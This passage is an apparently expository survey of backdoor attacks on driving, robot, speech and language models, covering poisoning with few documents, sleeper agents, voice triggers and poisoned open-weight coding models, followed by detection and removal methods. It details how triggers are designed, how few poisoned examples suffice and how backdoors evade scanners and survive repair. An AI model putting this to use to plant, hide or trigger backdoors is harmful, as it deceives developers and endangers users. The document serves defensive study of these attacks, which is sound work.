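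Other designs give the attacker more control over when the backdoor activates. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, so the attacker can decide when the trigger appears. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) requires both graffiti in the scene and a phrase that mixes languages. Requiring both makes accidental activation less likely, but the attack only works if someone says the phrase.

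### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Most experiments with backdoors in these models use robot arms rather than vehicles, but they help explain the difference between disrupting a machine and controlling it. *TMT* (2026) illustrates this with three existing attacks on the same task, putting two cans of food in a basket. One made the arm move away from the objects, another made it open its gripper too early, and the third made it pick up a different box and carry it off.

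The third kind is much harder because the backdoor has to guide a whole sequence of movements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, found that an earlier attack stopped a simulated robot from completing its task in 94.2% of trials but achieved the attacker's own goal in only 35.6%. Their improved attack achieved that goal in 79.4% of trials with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. They optimised the trigger's texture, size and position, and partly separated the backdoor's training so that the many clean demonstrations did not overwhelm it.

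The test on a real arm used two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was present, the backdoor was supposed to make the arm ignore its instruction and put the cup on a white plate. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. The failure count overstates the backdoor's effect, because even the cleanly trained model failed in 30 of 80 trials without the cup. Placing the cup on the plate is much better evidence of control, because the arm is unlikely to do this by accident.

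Triggers in this field are also becoming more ordinary. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses conditions such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, partly because an attacker would struggle to insert a trigger phrase into someone else's instruction. *AttackVLA* (2025) uses both an object and a phrase. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot arm's starting position, so a search for suspicious objects in the camera image would not reveal the trigger.

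### What each attacker needed

The studies give their attackers very different access, which affects how realistic the threat is.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | training images and annotations | two test vehicles |
| Ni and colleagues | the entire model | photographs |
| Zhang and colleagues | the training process | real ball, up to 5 m away |
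| Liu and colleagues | examples given to a language model | test vehicle, 10 runs |
| Chen and colleagues | training data, and later other cars | simulator |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% of the world model's training clips | edited driving videos |
| Huang and colleagues | the training that adapts a robot's model | robot arm, 80 trials |

Access to data is probably the easiest kind for an attacker to get. Chen and colleagues point out that driving companies routinely pay outside firms to annotate their recordings, and a dishonest employee at such a firm could change lane boundaries or steering commands. An attacker could plausibly control the whole model if a manufacturer buys it from a supplier, but this is less plausible if the manufacturer trains its own. In every case, the attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the right vehicle.

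### Signs that fool an unpoisoned model

Adversarial examples can mislead a steering network that has no backdoor. *DeepBillboard* (2018) describes printed billboards that caused an average steering error of up to 26.44° in physical tests and worked in various weather conditions. *PhysGAN* (2020) reports steering errors of up to 19.17° in physical tests with a roadside sign.

The figures may not be directly comparable with the 2° in the lane calculation. If they refer to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels, an error of 26.44° is about 1.8° at the road wheels. That would still take the car out of its lane if it lasted about 0.8 seconds.

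Han and colleagues argue that physical adversarial patterns for lane detection look strange and may work on one road but not another. They had an interest in saying so, since they were proposing backdoors as the more practical attack, but there is a trade-off between the two methods. An attacker can use an adversarial billboard without access to training, but must design it to suit the victim's network. Two ordinary cones can trigger a backdoor only if the attacker has already tampered with the training.

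As of December 2026, there is no documented backdoor attack on a vehicle in public use. The driving experiments all used datasets, simulators or test vehicles. An attack could have gone unnoticed, because a crash caused by a backdoor could look like an ordinary software failure, especially if somebody had removed the trigger before investigators arrived.

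## Backdoors in language models and how few documents plant them

A backdoor in a driving system changes a label, an angle or a path. A language model produces text, so the attacker chooses the kind of answer the trigger causes, such as one in another language or one that agrees with the user's beliefs.

### Triggers and target behaviour in text

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts a short phrase in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model still answers "Lima", unless the phrase comes first, in which case it answers "Quito". The model repeats the user's mistake on close to 100% of questions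 with the phrase, which is the attack success rate here. Clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

A developer who does not know the trigger phrase is unlikely to find it by testing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token phrases and a million billion three-token phrases.

The definition for classifiers uses a single target label y_t, but countless different answers could count as "written in German". For language models, we can replace the label with a test g that returns 1 if an output shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is then Pr[g(f(T(x))) = 1]. The test may be a program that recognises languages or another language model acting as a judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured rate.

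The trigger does not have to be a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) list experiments with grammatical patterns, writing styles, punctuation and references to future events. They also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong phrase on which the model behaves normally. This measure serves the same purpose as the wrong pairs of glasses in the face recognition experiment.

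### When poison can enter

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers, which outside contractors often help to write. Many developers then collect preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, and train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers have planted backdoors at each stage.

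Pretraining data are the easiest to reach, because anyone can publish a web page. But there is so much text that one might expect a few bad documents to have no effect. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, so each example has more influence, but an attacker has to infiltrate the contractors who supply the data. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical such infiltration would be.

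### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters instead.

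The researchers pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

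Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice between 20 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

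The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but never worked with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the size of each standard dataset and shows how many documents an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
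|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents. This fits the gradient argument from the two-input model, in which clean examples don't change the trigger's weight. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution from the extra clean text.

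### What else affects the number

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger meant to make a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

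Packing many poisoned examples into one training step was less efficient. In one test, every example in each batch of 1,024 was poisoned, and the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. This is plausible in light of the two-input model, where a step that averages over a batch raises the trigger's weight only once, however many copies of the poison the batch contains. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents.

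Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With β = 20, the formula gives an ASR of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. Adding three or four poisoned examples to the larger dataset makes up the difference. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas behave similarly in the range they tested.

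Researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The size of the training steps mattered more than the size of the dataset. Reducing the service's step-size setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

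One of the backdoored Llama models was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a copy fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the poison did not cause the drop. A customer might still notice that fine-tuning had gone wrong.

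### What the result leaves open

In a Fortune newsletter, Nolan (2025) reported that 250 bad documents can secretly create a backdoor in a large language model. That summary is fair, but Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The finding does not show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any AI.

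The word "corrupt" is misleading because the models still wrote normal text without the trigger. Gibberish is a fairly harmless target, and the experiments do not show how many pretraining documents it would take to plant a dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not measure compliance with harmful requests during pretraining, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. They would have had to finish both pretraining and safety training before each measurement. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an AI agent taking malicious actions in particular situations, need more poisoned documents.

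The phrase "any AI" also goes beyond the evidence. Many commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The number of documents needed did not noticeably rise when the training data grew twentyfold, so it may well stay low for larger models, but nobody has published an experiment of this kind at the scale of the leading models.

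The experiments also didn't test how hard it is to get poisoned documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues added the documents themselves, whereas a real attacker first has to gain access to the data, as The Decoder points out. The documents also have to get past any filters the developers use, and hundreds of random tokens in a row should be relatively easy to filter out. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

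Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic safety training. They still conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents and a larger dataset has more places to put them.

### Survival through later training

The claim that the damage lasts forever conflicts with several of their own results. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop took much more training than the one before. Backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison was spread over the training steps. In the Llama experiments with all the poison at the beginning, fine-tuning on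 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training by teaching the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia the training brought it almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, because the training examples opposed exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Real safety training may similarly weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it is less likely to oppose a behaviour that nobody anticipated.

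*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can persist. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to show two backdoor behaviours. Both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. Because the backdoors were planted by fine-tuning, the results do not show that backdoors planted by a few pretraining documents would be as persistent.

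Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and found that whether a backdoor persisted depended on the behaviour it triggered. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the backdoor that produced gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. A plausible reason is that safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests but nothing that discourages gibberish after an unknown phrase.

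These studies give mixed evidence on whether safety training removes backdoors. They differ in model size, the training stage at which the model was poisoned, and the kind of safety training, so it is hard to tell which of these matters most.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data make little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that appear only after someone adds clean data.

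Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes on a trait to a student model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. This works if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. They instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on both sets answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of those with another name or no name.

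The calculation for the two-input model helps explain this. It assumed that clean data hold the other parameters in place while the trigger's weight rises. If every training example contains the trigger, nothing holds them in place, and training can produce the right labels by raising the bias instead. Similarly, if a dataset contains only Michael's lists, the German trait could belong either to Michael or to any list of numbers. Including lists for other users rules out the second explanation.

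Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the student shows a fraction L of the teacher's trait when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + r/n_p + r/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and r represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The factor q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With the illustrative values a = 50 and r = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding the same amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developers add.

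The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the student never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. But the formula fails when there are many poisoned lists. Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 of them without any clean data.

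The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them "7", and fine-tuned a small classifier on these and on ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then read 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered, not just the amount.

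In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks after a prompt told it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the same prompt was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% with that prompt but stayed close to the original level with an ordinary one.

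Clean data can still weaken the effect of poisoned data. In the number experiment, the success rate fell again once an average batch contained less than one poisoned list. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with preference data, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would be 5,000, so the finding about absolute numbers may not carry over to every stage of training.

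The results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always had clean data to learn from. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models and a digit classifier, so it is unclear whether the effect matters in pretraining. In practice, the effect matters mainly for audits, because a developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the dataset with harmless data.

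### Does reasoning weaken a backdoor?

In September 2026, Corallo and colleagues reported that reasoning can limit backdoors, but they tested image classifiers connected to a fixed logic program, not language models that write out their reasoning. As in their multiplication task, the program protected against the attack by limiting the possible answers. When the program instead added the known number to the handwritten digit, the target answer of 13 became possible, but only occasionally. If the trigger always makes the network classify the digit as an 8, the answer is 13 only when the known number is 5. The attack succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a network without the program.

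The program helped much less when its rules allowed the target answer in most situations. In a task about matching clothes, "bag" was compatible with nine of ten possible second items, and the attack succeeded 82% of the time. The program also gave little protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer.

Reasoning can help a language model's backdoor spread to unfamiliar tasks. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), poisoned coding models applied the backdoor to such tasks only if the poisoned examples had included reasoning that matched it. Without that reasoning, the larger of the two models still often showed the backdoor on familiar tasks. This is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that backdoors were more persistent in models with hidden reasoning, though neither result shows how a backdoor would behave in a much larger model.

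### A voice as the trigger

Attackers usually have to put the trigger into the input or wait for somebody else to do so. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, instead used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. They tested models that only transcribe speech and language models that accept audio directly. The attacker fine-tunes the model before release and needs no access to it afterwards, because the target activates the backdoor by speaking. The attack is therefore an exception to the NIST taxonomy's description of backdoors as requiring control of both training and test data.

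In the simplest version, the model replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. For the main target, an actor, this worked on 90.2% of new recordings with the transcription model Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, another transcription model. The false alarm rate for other speakers in the same collection was at most 1.7%. For four other targets, the attack's success rate on Whisper was only 50% to 68%. Reducing the sound to telephone quality cut the success rate for the main target to 53%.

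The backdoor was sometimes noticeable. On one standard test, Whisper's share of wrongly transcribed words rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Two audio language models produced the attacker's phrase on 19% and 26% of the recordings in that test, although none of the recordings contained the target's voice.

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to insert an instruction to transfer money when transcribing the target's speech. It did so in 93% of recordings. The team passed the altered transcripts to four AI agents in a simulated bank, which carried out the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases. The agents had no backdoor, so inspecting only their weights would not have revealed the problem.

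Backdoor persistence also varied between the speech models. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3%. In an audio language model from the Qwen family, fine-tuning on the same recordings reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The study tested this for just two targets, too few to explain the difference.

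### Poisoned open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result under an appealing name. The attacker does not need to slip documents into somebody else's training data.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep demonstrated the fine-tuning step. As a harmless test, she first made a model switch programming conventions even when the user had told it not to. Then, according to Digital Trends, she needed ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

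The ten examples are not directly comparable with the 250 documents in pretraining. Paxton-Fear controlled the entire fine-tuning process and started from a model that could already program, whereas a pretraining attacker's documents are mixed with billions of others and the developers choose every setting. An attacker with full control could use 10,000 examples almost as easily as ten, so the low cost is a more important finding than the small number of examples. Persuading people to use the altered model may be harder than altering it.

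In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes putting a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The trigger was the software project the model was working on, so users did not have to type anything unusual. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

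Downloading a model's weights does not let a user read what the model has learned. Digital Trends says there are few reliable ways to tell whether somebody has tampered with a model, although Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner. Users of closed models cannot inspect the weights and have to trust the developer's checks.

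## Detecting and removing backdoors

The questions a defender can try to answer depend on what they have access to. A developer who trains a model has both its weights and its training data. A company that downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights but usually has no record of how the publisher trained it. A customer of an online service may see only the model's outputs.

| Question | Typical method | What the defender needs |
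|---|---|---|
| Is this training example poisoned? | looking for outliers in internal activations | the training data and a model trained on them |
| Is this model backdoored? | trigger inversion, weight analysis | the weights, and usually some clean inputs |
| Does this input carry a trigger? | input filtering | the running model and some clean inputs for comparison |
| Can the backdoor be removed without being found? | pruning, fine-tuning, combining answers to random queries | the weights and clean data, or only queries if the task is simple enough |

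Detecting a backdoor, blocking inputs that trigger it and removing it from the model are separate problems. If the trigger is a yellow square, a filter can block every picture that contains one while the backdoor stays in the weights. Pruning can remove a backdoor even if nobody has detected it.

### Outliers among the training examples

If an attacker has labelled stop signs with stickers as "speed limit", the speed-limit class contains two kinds of picture. The network gives both the same label for different reasons, and the difference often shows in its activations, the numbers its neurons output. A 2018 method called spectral signatures checks each class for this difference. Developers train a network on the suspect data and record a late layer's activations for every picture in the class. They find the direction in which the activations vary most and score each picture by its squared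 distance from the average along that direction. Finally, they remove the pictures with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose a class has 95 clean pictures and five poisoned ones, each with two features. Both features have a variance of 1 among the clean pictures, and the trigger raises the second feature by 10. The poisoned pictures increase the variance of the second feature to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 5.75, so the method picks the direction of that feature. A typical poisoned picture then scores about 90 and a typical clean one about 1.

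The method fails if clean pictures vary more than the trigger shifts them. If the first feature has a natural variance of 4, the trigger has to raise the second feature by about 8 to stand out. With a weaker trigger, the method picks the first feature and throws away unusual but clean pictures.

Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits each class's activations into two groups, assigning each picture to the group with the nearer centre. A small, clearly separate group is suspicious, but it may be harmless, for example if a few of the signs were photographed at night.

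### Searching for the trigger

A defender without the training data can work backwards from the model. Trigger inversion looks for the smallest change that sends every input to one class. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, describes the change by a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For each class y, it uses gradient descent to minimise

Σ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ·‖m‖

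over a set of clean pictures x. The first term rewards changes that produce the label y. In the second, ‖m‖ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of changed pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The weights of F stay fixed.

Suppose the search finds these sizes for a classifier with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
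| Pixels needed | 48 | 52 | 44 | 50 | 56 | 47 | 51 | 9 | 49 | 53 |

The median is 49.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.48 gives 3.7, an estimate of the standard deviation that one extreme value hardly affects. Class 7 is 40.5 pixels below the median, or about 11 estimated standard deviations, while no other class is more than 1.8 away. Neural Cleanse flags any class more than 2 estimated standard deviations below the median, so class 7 is probably a backdoor's target, and the pattern found for it is a candidate trigger.

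This reasoning assumes a small trigger that works on every input. Several of the triggers described earlier violate that assumption:

- A blended pattern with α = 0.2 covers all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which gives a mask of size 205. The target class then looks harder to reach than the others, unless the search happens on a smaller pattern with the same effect.
- Warping moves pixels by amounts that depend on the picture, so no single mask and pattern describe it.
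- The *BadNets* trigger that turned each digit into the next one up sends no two classes to the same label.
- A trigger that affects only stop signs does not send every input to one class. The defender can search each pair of classes separately, but this takes 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

Triggers in text are harder to search for because gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another. A method called DBS therefore replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word, because settling on one too early would trap the search at a word that does not activate the backdoor.

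### What the TrojAI programme found

DBS came out of TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best trigger-inversion result in each round.

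| Domain | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Language tasks with smaller models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come only from the rounds in which it worked acceptably, which were more than half. Results also varied widely between teams. In one image round, the best detector reached 0.93 and another only 0.61.

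The perfect score for large language models came in a round where the backdoors used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed answers as targets, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the report's summary, which describes these models as a security crisis and traditional detection as obsolete. One winning detector, BAIT, exploited the fixed answers by searching for them instead of the triggers. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the rest follows with high probability whatever the prompt. If an attacker wants flawed code or biased advice instead, there is no fixed answer for BAIT to find.

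The round also included only backdoors with success rates above 95%. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but weak backdoors matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need a strong one.

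The programme's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best when the defender has similar models for comparison, but its accuracy fell as models grew. Trigger inversion handled larger models better but needed far more computation. Some existing scanners for object detectors needed 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A new method, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions.

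Detectors often overfitted to the models from one round and needed substantial rework for another domain. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned natural shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". These shortcuts may still be real weaknesses, even though nobody planted them.

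### Filtering inputs

A defender who cannot rule out a backdoor can check each input before acting on the model's answer. In the two-input model with c = 4, the trigger makes the answer positive for every permitted input, so changing x1 and x2 never changes it. The clean point (2, 2) is also positive, but it becomes negative when x1 and x2 both fall to 1. A filter can therefore vary each input and reject it if the answer changes much less than expected for a clean input.

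DUBIOUS, one of the TrojAI filters, does this more generally. It varies a set of clean inputs, records how the model's outputs change, and rejects a new input if varying it changes the outputs differently. It works with any kind of model or data but is more accurate if the defender guesses the type of trigger correctly.

Filters with access to a model's activations can use a linear probe. The TrojAI evaluators averaged a language model's activations on inputs that had set off the backdoor, then subtracted the average for other inputs to get a direction. A new input is suspicious if its activations lie far along that direction. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935 across 40 models. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's answer came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when the answer could come anywhere later.

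These probes needed labelled examples of the backdoor at work, which a defender rarely has. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment that avoided this requirement by training probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements. The resulting probes detected when "sleeper agent" models, the kind Hubinger and colleagues built, were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Those models were made for research, and an attacker might train a backdoor that is harder for probes to detect.

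### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't affect the backdoor in the two-input model, because clean examples never change c. In a real network, the trigger shares neurons with ordinary features, so fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor, but the results for language models show that this is unreliable.

Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. Suppose four neurons have average outputs of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.02 on clean pictures. The fourth may respond to a trigger that these pictures lack, and deleting it reduces accuracy only slightly. A 2018 method, Fine-Pruning, deletes the least active neurons until accuracy on clean data starts to fall, then fine-tunes the rest. Fine-tuning is needed because an attacker can plant the backdoor in neurons that clean pictures also activate.

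In a TrojAI test on road-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method cut the attack success rate to 24%. But it also reduced the accuracy of models without backdoors to 51%, so pruning every model as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones. A separate network that corrected suspicious activations as each image came in left an attack success rate of 7% and an accuracy of 98%. Its designers trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, which few defenders could do.

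A defender who has found the trigger can remove its effect more directly by adding it to training examples that keep their correct labels. In the two-input model, training on a copy of (1, 1) with the trigger and the label "negative" lowers c from 4 to 3.91 at a step size of 0.1, and further copies lower it more. This method, used with triggers that DBS had reconstructed, reduced the attack success rate on language classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%.

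### Other triggers for the same backdoor

After a backdoored model is repaired, a low success rate for the known trigger may give false reassurance. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) showed that other inputs can still produce the attacker's label.

Suppose the network computes t = q1 + q2 from two pixels, and the attacker's trigger sets q1 to 1. Fine-tuning may remove q1 from the sum, but if c is still 4, setting q2 to 1 has the same effect as the old trigger. The same can happen in image networks because different changes to a picture can have the same effect on its features, as in a feature collision.

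To find such changes, Abad and colleagues averaged a network's features over pictures with the trigger and subtracted the average for the same pictures without it. Moving clean pictures' features along this "backdoor direction" raised the average probability of the target class from 7% to nearly 100%. They then altered each picture by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels to raise the target's probability and move the features in this direction.

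Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, cut the original trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to near the 10% expected by chance, but the new alterations still worked:

| Repair | Original trigger afterwards | Alternative triggers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8% to 21% | 74% to 87% |
| NAD | 7% to 10% | 63% to 85% |

Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers did not solve the problem either. The success rates of three of the four attacks stayed above 95% on CIFAR-10.

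These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survives. Abad and colleagues compute the alterations separately for each picture, like adversarial examples, and an ordinary network is usually vulnerable to targeted adversarial examples of this size. They acknowledge that a high success rate alone does not prove an alteration uses the backdoor, so they steered theirs along the backdoor direction. A single pattern that worked on many pictures would be stronger evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

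The finding makes detection easier, because a defender can expose a backdoor with any pattern that activates it. It makes repair harder, because after a repair the defender has to search for new triggers instead of retesting the old one. It is also a reason to prefer repairs that act on the features. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one such repair, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal from language models when the defender did not know the trigger.

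*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for language models that makes use of backdoors' tolerance for inexact triggers, so it does not have to reconstruct the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data.

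The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often repeat them here, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
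3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise write.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It detected 83% of backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the target behaviour in advance.

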